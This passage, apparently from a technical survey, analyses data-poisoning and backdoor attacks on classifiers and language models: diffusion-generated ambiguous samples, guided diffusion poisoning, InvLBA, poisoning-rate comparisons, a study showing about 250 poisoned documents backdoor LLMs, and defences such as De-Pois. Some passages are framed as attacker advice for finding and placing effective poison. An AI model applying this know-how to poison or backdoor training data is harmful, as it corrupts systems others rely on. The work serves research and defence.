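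Wei and colleagues also steered the diffusion model with two classifiers at once, towards images that one classifier would confidently label "3" and the other would confidently label "7". The resulting images lie between the two classifiers' boundaries, and neither classifier has to be undecided. People disagreed about these images more often than about images steered to a tie in a single classifier.

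### Whether people see two classes

In the digit study, people answered without a time limit, and each image received about six answers. The researchers first discarded images that missed their target. For images steered to a tie, the classifier had to give each of the two digits more than 40%. They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. They called an image biased if nearly all the answers named the same one of the two digits.

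Successful and biased images together made up almost 80% of the total, but this overstates how many were ambiguous, because a biased image looks like one clear digit to people. People gave nearly unanimous answers for about half the images. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. An image with six answers counts as a success even if only one person disagrees or presses the wrong key, so evenly split images were probably rarer than these figures suggest.

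For one of the networks, a small version of VGG, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, but further training on the participants' answers raised it to 0.74. An attacker with many human judgments could therefore steer a diffusion model with a classifier that predicts human disagreement much better. The generated images may improve less than the classifier does. When Wei and colleagues tuned classifiers to individual people and generated images meant to make particular pairs of people disagree, the success rate rose by only about 3 percentage points.

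The companion study of faces, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, collected 22,450 answers on 1,678 images. Successful and biased images again made up nearly 80%, although the two intended emotions together needed only 60% of the answers for an image to count. Each face appeared for just 200 milliseconds, so some of the disagreement may come from hurried viewing.

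In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) steered Stable Diffusion with prompts instead of a classifier. They blended the text embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit", which are the vectors that encode each prompt for the model, and generated 300 images from blends that were 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people and eight classifiers then judged each image as duck or rabbit.

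At a guidance scale of 7.5, people were evenly split between duck and rabbit when the blend contained about 48% rabbit. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was evenly split at about 42%. The fitted curves imply that only about one person in five would choose rabbit at that blend. At every guidance scale, all eight classifiers switched to rabbit at a lower percentage than people did. Most did the same, by a smaller margin, in a second test with elephants and rabbits. Stronger guidance also narrowed the range of ambiguous blends. For people, the change from duck to rabbit was more than 1.5 times as steep at a scale of 5 as at 2.5. The participants saw each image for half a second and had to choose one of the two animals, so the study doesn't show whether they would have accepted the images as pictures of real animals.

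The mismatch also occurs with real photographs. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight classifiers with human answers on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, each judged by about 50 people. On these photographs and a set of faces, the classifiers' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at between 0.24 and 0.55. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight classifiers agreed while the people did not. That share overstates how many photographs are ambiguous, since one dissenting answer out of 50 counts as disagreement.

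This mismatch need not hurt an attacker who chooses the labels. If people can read a picture as either a cat or a dog, but a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 95%, then labelling the picture "cat" gives it a training weight of 0.95. That is almost twice the weight of a picture on the classifier's boundary, and a reviewer still has little reason to object to the label. Steering towards both human ambiguity and classifier error would therefore be a better way to find such pictures than steering towards the classifier's boundary, but it requires a good model of human judgment.

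### In-between samples without steering

A diffusion model can also produce in-between samples without any guidance. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one on 50,000 numbers drawn from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A number halfway between neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from both, so it practically never occurs in the data. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in these gaps. The researchers call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the separate clusters in the data.

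Diffusion models produce these in-between samples because the score they learn is too smooth. When little noise remains, the exact score changes abruptly in the middle of the gap between two clusters, from pointing strongly toward one to pointing strongly toward the other. A neural network learns a more gradual change, so it pushes samples near the middle only weakly, and they can get stuck there. Aithal and colleagues confirmed this by running the same sampler with the exact score, which produced no in-between samples.

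Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out a case with just two training points, at −1 and +1. After adding noise of variance $t$, the best guess of the original value behind a noisy value $x$ is $\tanh(x/t)$. At $t = 0.01$, this guess goes from −0.96 to +0.96 as $x$ goes from −0.02 to +0.02. A model that uses the exact score therefore sends practically every sample back to one of the two training points, so it only reproduces its training data.

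Chen found that networks trained with a penalty on large weights learn a score function close to three straight lines. The learned score matches the exact one within $\kappa\sqrt{t}$ of each training point and everywhere outside the gap between them. In the middle of the gap, the learned score slopes gently where the exact score jumps. Samples that start there then spread out over the whole gap instead of collapsing onto a training point.

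Since $\sqrt{t}$ is the standard deviation of the noise, a sample ends up in the gap if the noise moves it more than $\kappa$ standard deviations towards the other training point. The share of such samples is about $\Phi(-\kappa)$, or 2.3% for $\kappa = 2$ and 0.13% for $\kappa = 3$. A network that fits the score more accurately has a larger $\kappa$, so it produces fewer such samples.

The experiments by Aithal and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. More training data and more denoising steps each reduced the number of in-between samples. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made samples in the wider gap much rarer. For a GAN with a fixed Lipschitz constant, by contrast, the minimum share of such samples grows with the distance. With 25 clusters on a square grid, the model filled in only the gaps between nearest neighbours. An attacker can therefore expect accidental mixtures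 mainly between classes that are already similar.

On images, mode interpolation tends to produce impossible pictures instead of ambiguous ones. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on drawings that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its output repeated a shape, for example by showing two clear squares. The interpolation happened in the network's internal features, not in the pixels. A model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers, though still recognizable as hands, and they suggest that interpolation was the cause here too.

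Anyone who runs the generator can find many of these samples, because their estimate $\hat x_0$ keeps changing late in generation. A threshold on this variation flagged 95% of the drawings with repeated shapes and 5% of the proper ones. For hands, it flagged 80% of the abnormal images and 19% of the normal ones. Aithal and colleagues intended this method for discarding bad output, but an attacker could use it to collect samples from between clusters.

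### Mixed images as poison

*The Art of Deception*, a conference poster by Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), uses mixed images for poisoning. Its "Chimera Images", made with generative AI, combine visual features of two classes in one object. According to the abstract, training on them lowers accuracy on the targeted class in CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower pictures without affecting other classes, and the images get past current defences. The worked example with two bell curves predicts this one-sided damage for ambiguous samples. The abstract gives no accuracy figures or poisoning rate, so the result can't be compared with pGAN's. It also describes the labels as correct, which is debatable for an object that combines two classes.

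### Guided diffusion poisoning: better starting images

Many clean-label attacks slightly change the pixels of randomly chosen genuine images, but some images make much better starting points than others. Souri and colleagues developed guided diffusion poisoning, which generates good starting images from scratch. They wanted these images to clearly belong to their labelled class.

The method builds on gradient matching. Suppose an attacker wants a particular photograph of a dog, $x^*$, to be classified as a bird. Training on that photograph with the label "bird" would change the classifier's parameters in a certain direction. The attacker instead looks for pictures of birds, correctly labelled, that change the parameters in nearly the same direction. For a poisoned image $x$, the loss is

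$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, \text{bird}),\; \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x^*, \text{bird})\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. An earlier attack, Witches' Brew, lowers this loss by making small changes to real photographs. Sleeper Agent does the same for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data.

Guided diffusion poisoning has three steps:

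1. A diffusion model generates bird images under two kinds of guidance. A classifier steers towards "bird", and the gradient-matching loss steers weakly towards images that would make good poison.
2. An existing attack such as Witches' Brew then changes the pixels of each generated image, usually by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.
3. The attacker keeps the images with the lowest loss and puts them in the training set in place of randomly chosen genuine birds.

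The poisoning term in the first step has to stay weak. An easy way to imitate the gradient of a dog labelled "bird" is to draw that dog, so strong guidance would push the image out of its labelled class and reduce its quality. With weak guidance, the generated birds still look like birds, and the dog photograph mainly affects their colours. The two guidance terms conflict, as they do when steering towards a boundary, but here the classifier's term is strong enough to keep the image in its labelled class.

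The next table compares the method with Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent started from real images. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Success from real images | Success from guided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0% | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0.004% | 0% | 50% |
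| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 13.4% | 35.3% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3.5% | 14.0% |

Each targeted result in the table comes from only ten pairs of a target image and a poison class, so 30% means three successes. The individual figures are therefore uncertain, but the guided images did better in every comparison. They also improved two older targeted attacks, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. When the attacker designed the poison on ResNet-18 and the victim used the larger ResNet-34, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with 25 guided images and 2.5% of the time with 25 real ones. Against MobileNet-V2, a quite different network, it succeeded only 13.75% of the time even with 100 guided images.

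It is less clear how much of the gain comes from guidance. The attacker generates many more images than needed and keeps the best, and this selection might also help an attack that starts from real photographs. However, Sleeper Agent already selects real images that produce large gradients, and the guided images still outperform it.

To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked people to classify 500 generated starting images and 500 genuine CIFAR-10 images. The participants chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the genuine ones. The generated images were thus slightly clearer than real photographs, probably because the classifier had steered them towards recognisable examples. The participants saw the images before the second step changed their pixels, so the test doesn't show whether the finished poison would have looked suspicious.

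Souri and colleagues used diffusion models trained on the same data as the victim's classifier, so the attacker needs all or most of that data. In their main tests, the attacker also knew the design of the victim's network. The researchers leave open whether a general text-to-image model with suitable prompts would work as well.

### Backdoors in generated training data

People with few training images can use a diffusion model to generate more, which gives attackers another opportunity to poison the training set. InvLBA, Xiang and colleagues' attack on such generated data, changes the latent code partway through generation. In the main tests, the victim generated four new images from each real one, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the target class. For a dataset with ten classes of 100 real images each, that is about 2% of the enlarged training set.

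Xiang and colleagues compared InvLBA with six earlier attacks on six small image collections. The two strongest earlier attacks, COMBAT and Narcissus, both use a surrogate classifier to learn a faint pixel pattern. When the training set included generated images as well as natural ones, COMBAT's average success rate fell from 22.7% to 7.9% and Narcissus's from 25.3% to 18.4%. InvLBA averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a collection with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a small part of CIFAR-10.

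Their explanation is that pixel triggers leave a clean classifier too confident in generated images, but this only partly fits the results. On the pet photographs, the classifier's confidence hardly differed between natural and generated images, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. On the ImageNet subset, InvLBA left the classifier more confident than pixel triggers did on natural images. That should have made InvLBA the weaker attack, but it succeeded 72.4% of the time and COMBAT only 40.9%.

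Two other features of InvLBA may matter more. The remaining denoising steps can turn a large latent change into natural-looking detail, whereas a pixel trigger has to be faint to go unnoticed. The attacker also fits the change to a surrogate classifier, so some triggered test images might fool even a classifier trained on clean data. The attack would then partly be an evasion attack. Measuring its success rate on an unpoisoned classifier would show whether this happens.

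Twenty participants, briefed on what backdoor triggers typically look like, tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The test shows that the poisoned images do not stand out, but it does not show that every generated image matches its label.

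## How small a share of poisoned data is enough

A poisoning rate means little unless it is clear whether it is a share of the target class or of the whole training set. In the tests of InvLBA, the attacker poisoned 20% of the target class, which was only about 2% of the enlarged training set.

### What the percentages count

If all the poisoned images are in one class, they make up a larger share of that class than of the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so 300 poisoned images are 6% of one class and 0.6% of the whole set. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so 50 poisoned images are 10% of one class and 0.1% of the whole set. ImageNet has a thousand classes with somewhat more than 1,200 images each, so poisoning 0.1% of it with correctly labelled images from one class would require nearly the whole class.

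In the CARA experiments on text, the poisoning rate is a share of the class the attacker altered, so a rate of 1% is 0.5% of the whole set if there are two equally common classes. Carlini's rate is a share of the unlabelled data. On STL-10, 0.1% of that data is 100 images, a tenth of the number of labelled images the victim had (1,000).

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that replacing genuine examples with poisoned ones makes an attack easier than adding poisoned ones does, because replacement shrinks the clean data. If the attacker had added pGAN's 400 generated 5s to the training set instead of swapping them for genuine ones, the poison would have made up 29% of the set instead of 40%.

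### The main results side by side

The table uses each study's own denominator. A dash marks a figure that does not accompany the result.

| Goal | Attack | Share poisoned | Number | Result | Without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | pGAN, 3s against 5s | 40% of the set | 400 | over 12% error | 2.5% |
| General accuracy | Optimised points, 7s against 1s, no filter | 20% of the set | – | 39.1% error | 3.7% |
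| One kind of error | pGAN, ten digits | 4% of the set | 400 | 13.1% of 3s read as 5s | 1.1% |
| One kind of error | Optimised points, linear classifier | about 4% of the set | 40 | about 50% error on 8s | about 20% |
| Trigger | CARA, "contradicts" to "follows" (MNLI) | 5% of the altered class | – | 98.9% success | 0.5% |
| Trigger | Label-consistent, perturbed images | 1.5% of the target class | 75 | over 50% success for half the classes | – |
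| Trigger | Checkerboard pattern | 0.04% of the set | 20 | 95.72% success | – |
| Single target | Carlini's paths, FixMatch | 0.1% of the unlabelled part | about 50 on CIFAR-10 | 20 of 24 attacks | – |
| Single target | Type I poisoning | 0.1% of the set | about 40 | 72–80% success | under 8% |
| Single target | Guided diffusion | 0.05% of the set | 25 | 3 of 10 attacks | – |

For attacks on a single target, the missing baselines (success rates without poisoning) are probably small. A classifier that gets 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong assigns a random photograph to one particular wrong class only about 0.6% of the time. CARA's results on SNLI showed that this isn't a safe assumption for attacks that use triggers.

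Attackers needed to poison tens of per cent of the training data to lower general accuracy, about 4% to cause one kind of error, and often well under 1% to attack a single target or plant a trigger. The studies used different data, classifiers and measures of success, so only the large differences between these groups are informative.

### Why triggers and single targets need less

The example with two bell curves at −1 and +1 shows why it takes much less poison to raise one kind of error than to lower overall accuracy. Suppose the attacker puts ambiguous points at 0 with the label "+", and the victim uses the midpoint classifier. To raise the error rate on "−" by one percentage point, the poison must make up 8% of the "+" class, or 4% of the whole set. To raise the total error rate by one point, it must make up 58% of the class, or 29% of the set, because errors on "+" fall almost as fast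 as errors on "−" rise.

A trigger needs less still because it has little clean data to compete with. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive this for a victim whose classifier reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. Let $\rho$ be the poisoned share of the set, $p(x)$ the density of clean inputs at $x$, $\tilde p(x)$ the density of poisoned ones, and $P(t \mid x)$ the clean probability of the target class $t$. After poisoning, the classifier gives that class the probability

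$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,P(t\mid x) + \rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,\tilde p(x)}.$$

If $x$ carries a pattern that never occurs in clean data, then $p(x)$ is zero and the probability is one, however small $\rho$ is. The limit is then how many examples a real network needs before it learns the pattern at all. At an ordinary input, the poison has to outweigh the clean data on the spot. With two classes, setting the expression to one half gives

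$$\frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\big(1 - 2P(t\mid x)\big).$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an input that clearly belongs to the other class is classified as the target class only if poisoned samples are about 1,000 times as concentrated around it as clean data. If the target class already has a probability of 45% for that input, a factor of 100 is enough. By this calculation, the tenfold reduction comes from the ambiguity of the input under attack, and the poisoned samples only have to be near it.

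### Results that don't fit

The attack in the second row of the table caused a large loss of accuracy at half of pGAN's poisoning rate, but its poison was conspicuous, and a filter removed most of the effect. So pGAN needs 40% partly because its poison is made to be hard to detect. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, also notes that plain label flipping did more damage than pGAN at 20% poison.

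*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) looks like a more serious exception. A single poisoned sample gave a test error of 54.8%, against 23.4% for an earlier attack. But 100 or 500 copies of the sample gave only 41.1%, and lower learning rates can weaken the attack. Plausibly, one sample can do this much only where training on it moves the parameters a long way in a few steps. That differs from training that averages over a large mixed dataset, so I would not compare this figure with the others.

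A small share of poisoned data is not always enough for a targeted attack. PoiCGAN was designed to cause only one kind of error, but it used eight malicious clients out of 20 because the server averages their models with those of the honest majority. Another targeted attack, which started from real photographs and poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10, failed in all ten attempts.

### An attack aimed at the region between classes

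Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Eminence in Shadow* that ambiguous poisoned samples help the attack. They report backdoors with 0.01% of the training set poisoned, which is five images in CIFAR-10.

They define ambiguity through the features $z$ that a network computes just before its final layer. If $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average features of two classes, the ambiguous band between them contains every $z$ for which

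$$\left|\left\langle z - \tfrac{\mu_a+\mu_b}{2},\; \mu_a - \mu_b\right\rangle\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The poisoned images look like ordinary photographs to a person but are ambiguous to a network. The attacker makes them without a generative model, by blending one faint pattern $\varphi$ into each image, $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\varphi$, and adjusting the pattern on a surrogate network until images of all classes have nearly the same features. The attacker then adds a few of these images to the training set, either relabelled as the target class or with their original labels.

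The theory says that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number $k$ of poisoned samples. An input in the band starts at most $\varepsilon$ short of the target class. Each poisoned sample shifts it by a random amount, on average $m > 0$ towards the target and never by more than $B$ in either direction. If the shifts are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of limited random quantities, gives

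$$\Pr\Big[\text{total shift} < \tfrac{km}{2}\Big] \le e^{-k m^2/8B^2},$$

and the input changes class once $km/2$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A companion bound says that lost accuracy grows only in proportion to $k/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set.

Even in the best case, where $m$ equals $B$, the bound guarantees only a 46% chance of success with five samples and 71% with ten. Guaranteeing 95% takes 24 samples, or 96 if $m$ is half of $B$. Feng and colleagues report that five to ten samples pushed the probability above 95% in their experiments. This result is consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound doesn't explain it.

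The proof depends on strong assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, so that training has a single best solution. Deep networks don't meet this condition, and the researchers call it a strong assumption. The poisoned samples must act independently, although they all carry the same pattern and have nearly the same features. The proof also assumes that few clean examples lie near the boundary and that the average shift points towards the target.

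The condition $km/2 > \varepsilon$ also depends on the size of the dataset. The proof estimates each sample's effect on the parameters as proportional to $1/N$, so in a dataset ten times as large, $m$ is a tenth as large and the attacker needs ten times as many samples to cross a band of the same width. On this reading, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of images.

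The theory also does not establish that the pattern moves images into the band, because the relevant result assumes that the cluster of triggered images lies about equally far from all the classes. Feng and colleagues argue that mixing classes during optimisation puts the cluster there, but the loss they minimise measures only how far triggered images are from one another, so it is just as low when the whole cluster lies on top of one class.

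Poisoning 0.01% of the training data gave attack success rates between 94.3% and 100% across three convolutional networks and three image collections. With three transformers, a newer type of network, the rates were between 87.4% and 100%. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, Narcissus, reached 39.1% on CIFAR-10. The success rate depended on the strength of the pattern, and rose from modest levels at $\alpha = 0.05$ to nearly 100% at 0.2.

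On TinyImageNet, where 0.01% is ten of 100,000 images, the accuracy of the convolutional networks fell by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points. That is too large a drop for ten images if the damage is proportional to the poisoned share, $k/N$, so some other difference in training may be responsible. The comparison of minimum rates is also questionable. It lists 7% as the rate BadNets, the original patch attack, needs to exceed 90% success, but other researchers reached that success rate with far less poisoned data.

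The biggest gap is that the main results don't include a control, the pattern's success rate on an unpoisoned classifier. A pattern that gives all images nearly the same features might send them all to one class even in a clean network. Clustering could also explain why so few poisoned samples are enough, even if ambiguity plays no part. If all triggered images have nearly the same features, a network that learns the label of five has practically learned the label of all. Separating the two explanations would require comparing this cluster with an equally tight one elsewhere, for example deep inside a class.

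The derivation by Wang, Li and Wong favours a third explanation, sparsity. It places poison where clean data is rare, which need not be between classes. The boundary is sparse when a gap separates the classes, but when they overlap, as with the bell curves at −1 and +1, it runs through the most crowded region, where poison competes with the most clean data.

### Real images from near the boundary

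A cleaner test keeps the trigger and the number of poisoned images fixed and changes only which images carry the trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on real CIFAR-10 photographs. A surrogate classifier estimated the probabilities of each image's true class and of the attacker's target class, and the attacker chose images for which these probabilities differed by at most 0.2. That gave 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. For most of the attacks tested, the attacker then added the trigger to these images and changed their labels to the target class.

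| Attack, no defence | Random images | Images near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 95.1% |

Choosing ambiguous images made every attack slightly weaker, so an attacker would need more of them for the same effect. Widening the permitted difference, which lets in less ambiguous images, raised the success rate. The small calculation about trigger weights predicts this. When the attacker changes the label, images from deep inside another class fit the new label worst, so they give the trigger the most weight. When the labels are correct, harder images give the trigger more weight, which is why they helped label-consistent backdoors.

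In this experiment, using ambiguous images near the class boundary helped the attacker only when the victim used some kind of defence. With any one of four defences in place, BadNets succeeded 20% to 31% of the time using boundary images, compared with 0.4% to 17% using random ones. He et al. explain part of this with a linear classifier and two classes that fill discs of radius $r$. Measured in units of the target class's own spread, the squared distance of a poisoned sample from that class approaches $4d^2/r^2$, where $d$ is its ordinary distance from the centre. If the centres are $3r$ apart, and one ignores the small displacement by the trigger, a sample from the middle of the other class scores 36 and one from its near edge scores 16, so the edge sample is less of an outlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger in the trained model and doesn't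 screen the data, yet BadNets succeeded 24.6% of the time against it with boundary images and 1.1% with random ones.

### Low rates without any in-between samples

A conditional GAN can also lower the poisoning rate by sharpening a boundary instead of blurring it. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who can change labels but not images. The trigger must therefore be something that some photographs already contain, such as a certain background colour.

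The generator takes an image, its class and a switch $c$ that is either 0 or 1. A discriminator keeps both kinds of output realistic, while a second network, the recogniser, learns to predict $c$ from the output. The generator is trained to make that prediction succeed, so it learns a trait that is easy to detect. Giving the networks the class as input discourages traits that only reflect the class. The attacker then runs the recogniser on the real training images, picks those that show the trait most strongly and relabels them as the target class. At test time, the generator adds the trait to any image.

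| Share of the set relabelled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 100% | 96.7% |
| 0.5% (250 images) | 100% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% (50 images) | 98.5% | 45.9% |

The researchers also removed the part of the loss that rewards an easily detected trait, and used the darkest images in the set instead. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned then fell from 98.5% to 2.87%. Fifty images had been enough because the original trait separates cleanly from everything else. The images are ordinary members of their classes with plainly wrong labels, so anyone who checked them would notice the errors, though there are only 50 to find.

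The low poisoning rate also makes the attack harder to detect through its side effects. Since the trait occurs naturally, some clean test images have it too, and the classifier gets those wrong. The resulting loss of accuracy grows with the number of relabelled images, and averaged 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

### Easy and hard targets

The same share of poisoned data can work much better on some targets than on others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes in turn. Each attack made faint changes to 500 correctly labelled images, or 1% of the training set, and was tried eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17.44% worked in less than 40% of trials.

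The researchers trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they labelled each test photograph correctly over all 40 epochs, to predict which photographs would be easy targets. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on planes that the networks nearly always got right, and 93.83% of the time on those with the least stable predictions. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors that the poisoning didn't cause. In a later analysis, the researchers removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and intended wrong class because a clean network already put the photograph in that class.

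Hard targets needed much more poison than easy ones for a similar success rate. In a test on ten easy and ten hard photographs, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on the easy ones with 50 poisoned images (0.1%). On the hard ones, it succeeded 63.8% of the time with 500 images and 72.5% with 2,500, fifty times as many as were used on the easy ones.

The ambiguity that seems to matter here is the target's, and it isn't visible in a finished classifier. Among planes that the attacker wanted classified as birds, one group of easy targets had an average final confidence of 0.9999 in the correct class, slightly higher than the hard targets' 0.9985. The two groups could be told apart only by how much the classifier wavered on them during training.

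The measure is also much weaker outside the extremes. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. It failed on TinyImageNet, where in one comparison attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time on targets predicted to be hard and 25% of the time on those predicted to be easy. The researchers attribute this failure to the small number of training images per class, which makes predictions erratic during training.

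Success also depends on which class the attacker wants. Ships were misclassified as one class 93% of the time and as another only 67%. A second measure partly tracks this difference. It is the size of the smallest single gradient step on the target, computed with the wrong label, that changes a clean network's prediction. For ships, it averaged 0.085 for the easiest class and 0.119 for the hardest, but for horses the order was reversed.

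### Number or share as datasets grow

Larger datasets make an attack harder if it needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of samples. The best evidence on this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned samples trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

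The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The necessary share therefore fell more than twentyfold while the number of documents stayed the same. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% to make it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, which suggests that success depends on how many steps contain poison.

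This fits the argument about competition, since clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken the backdoor, whatever the amount. The backdoor's success rate did fall slowly when training continued on clean data alone.

The evidence is thinner for attacks on a single target. Fifty images made with guided diffusion succeeded in seven of ten attempts on CIFAR-10 and five of ten on ImageNet, where they were a 25 times smaller share of the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* cites a theorem in which the number of poisoned samples that is enough grows more slowly than the training set. If the attacker's goal already has a reasonable chance of happening without an attack, replacing roughly $\sqrt N$ of $N$ training samples is enough. Ignoring the theorem's slowly growing factors, that is 100 of 10,000 samples (1%) or 1,000 of a million (0.1%).

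Ambiguous samples meant to shift a boundary carry no trigger, and genuine examples of both classes counteract their effect. For the midpoint classifier, the effect depends only on the poisoned share of the training data. When Muñoz-González and colleagues used larger training sets, pGAN did less damage at the same 20% share, even though the number of generated images rose from 200 to 2,000.

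## Detecting and limiting ambiguous poison

An attacker who wants to shift a class boundary needs far more poisoned samples than one who plants a backdoor, so a defender has more of them to find. But most detectors look for samples that lie far from their class, contradict their label or carry an unusual pattern, and a well-made sample that lies between two classes does none of these. A defender can also leave the poison in place and limit how much any one sample can change the model.

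### Distance from the class

A distance filter discards samples that lie far from the other members of their class. In the example with bell curves centred at −1 and +1, poison at 0 is one standard deviation from the "+" mean. Because 32% of genuine "+" examples lie further out, any threshold strict enough to catch the poison would discard them too. The distance filter tested on pGAN removed a larger share of the genuine digits than of the generated ones.

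In *De-Pois*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a more elaborate detector on pGAN's images. The defender starts with trusted data equal to 20% of the training set, enlarges it with a conditional GAN, and trains a second GAN on the result. The second GAN's discriminator then scores every training image together with its label. The defender discards images that score more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average of the enlarged trusted set. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this also discards about 2.5% of the clean images.

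On CIFAR-10, with pGAN's weight $\alpha$ set to 0.5, De-Pois averaged 15% higher accuracy and 7% higher recall than a filter based on distance from the class centre. But Chen and colleagues also report a 3% higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the distance filter. These figures can't all be right, because a detector with higher accuracy and recall on the same data must also have a higher F1 score. pGAN also produces some plainly mislabelled images, and the overall scores don't show whether De-Pois caught those or the ambiguous ones.

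*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) showed on handwritten digits that an attacker who knows the defense's design can copy its discriminator and alter images until they pass.

Smutny (2025) used discriminators more directly, training one for each MNIST digit on 1,000 clean images and then testing it on 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 mislabeled images of other digits. Most discriminators scored their own digit higher than most of the others, but the one for 4 scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s. A discriminator that accepts a clear 9 as a 4 is unlikely to reject an image halfway between the two.

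In a second test, the discriminators flagged every image with a strong enough perturbation, but Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, so they would also flag roughly half of the clean images. The tests included no generated boundary samples. pGAN's generator trains against a discriminator much like these, so its images should score well.

### Labels that look improbable

A classifier trained on trusted data has a high loss on samples when it assigns their labels a low probability, so ranking the training set by loss moves wrong labels towards the top. Turner and colleagues tried this on the original backdoor attack, in which most labels are wrong. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, compared with an average of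 0.6 in a random selection of the same size. Removing those 300 would still leave about 80 poisoned images in the training set.

Ambiguous samples rank much lower by loss. In the bell-curve example, a point at −3 labelled "+" has a loss of 6.0 under the true probabilities. A point at 0 has a loss of only 0.69, and about 16% of genuine examples have a higher loss. In a training set of 50,000, an inspector who checked the highest losses first would go through nearly 8,000 genuine examples before reaching the poison, and would find nothing wrong with its label.

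The perturbed images in label-consistent backdoors should rank high by loss, because the attacker chose the perturbations to raise a classifier's loss. But loss ranking only selects images for review, and a reviewer who sees a bird labelled "bird" will probably keep the poisoned image.

### Samples that change together

The paths of unlabelled images in semi-supervised learning are easier to detect because the images on a path depend on one another. Carlini proposed two defences.

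One defence examines the images themselves. Pixel blends of two photographs lie on a straight line in pixel space, and a search that tests random sets of images for this finds them in under ten minutes on a GPU. This search doesn't detect images generated along a path through a GAN's latent space. A more general version groups images by pixel distance, repeatedly merging the two closest groups until the remaining distances exceed a limit. The poisoned images ended up in the largest group, and deleting that group stopped the attack completely. Carlini expects that an attacker could evade this defence by slightly shifting the images or changing their colours, which would make neighbouring images on the path far apart in pixel space.

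The second defence records the model's predictions on every unlabelled image after each epoch. Let $\Delta_k(u)$ be the change in the class probabilities for image $u$ from epoch $k$ to the next. If $u$ influences $v$, the prediction for $v$ should change in a similar way one epoch later. The score for the pair is essentially

$$\sum_k \big\|\Delta_k(u) - \Delta_{k+1}(v)\big\|^2,$$

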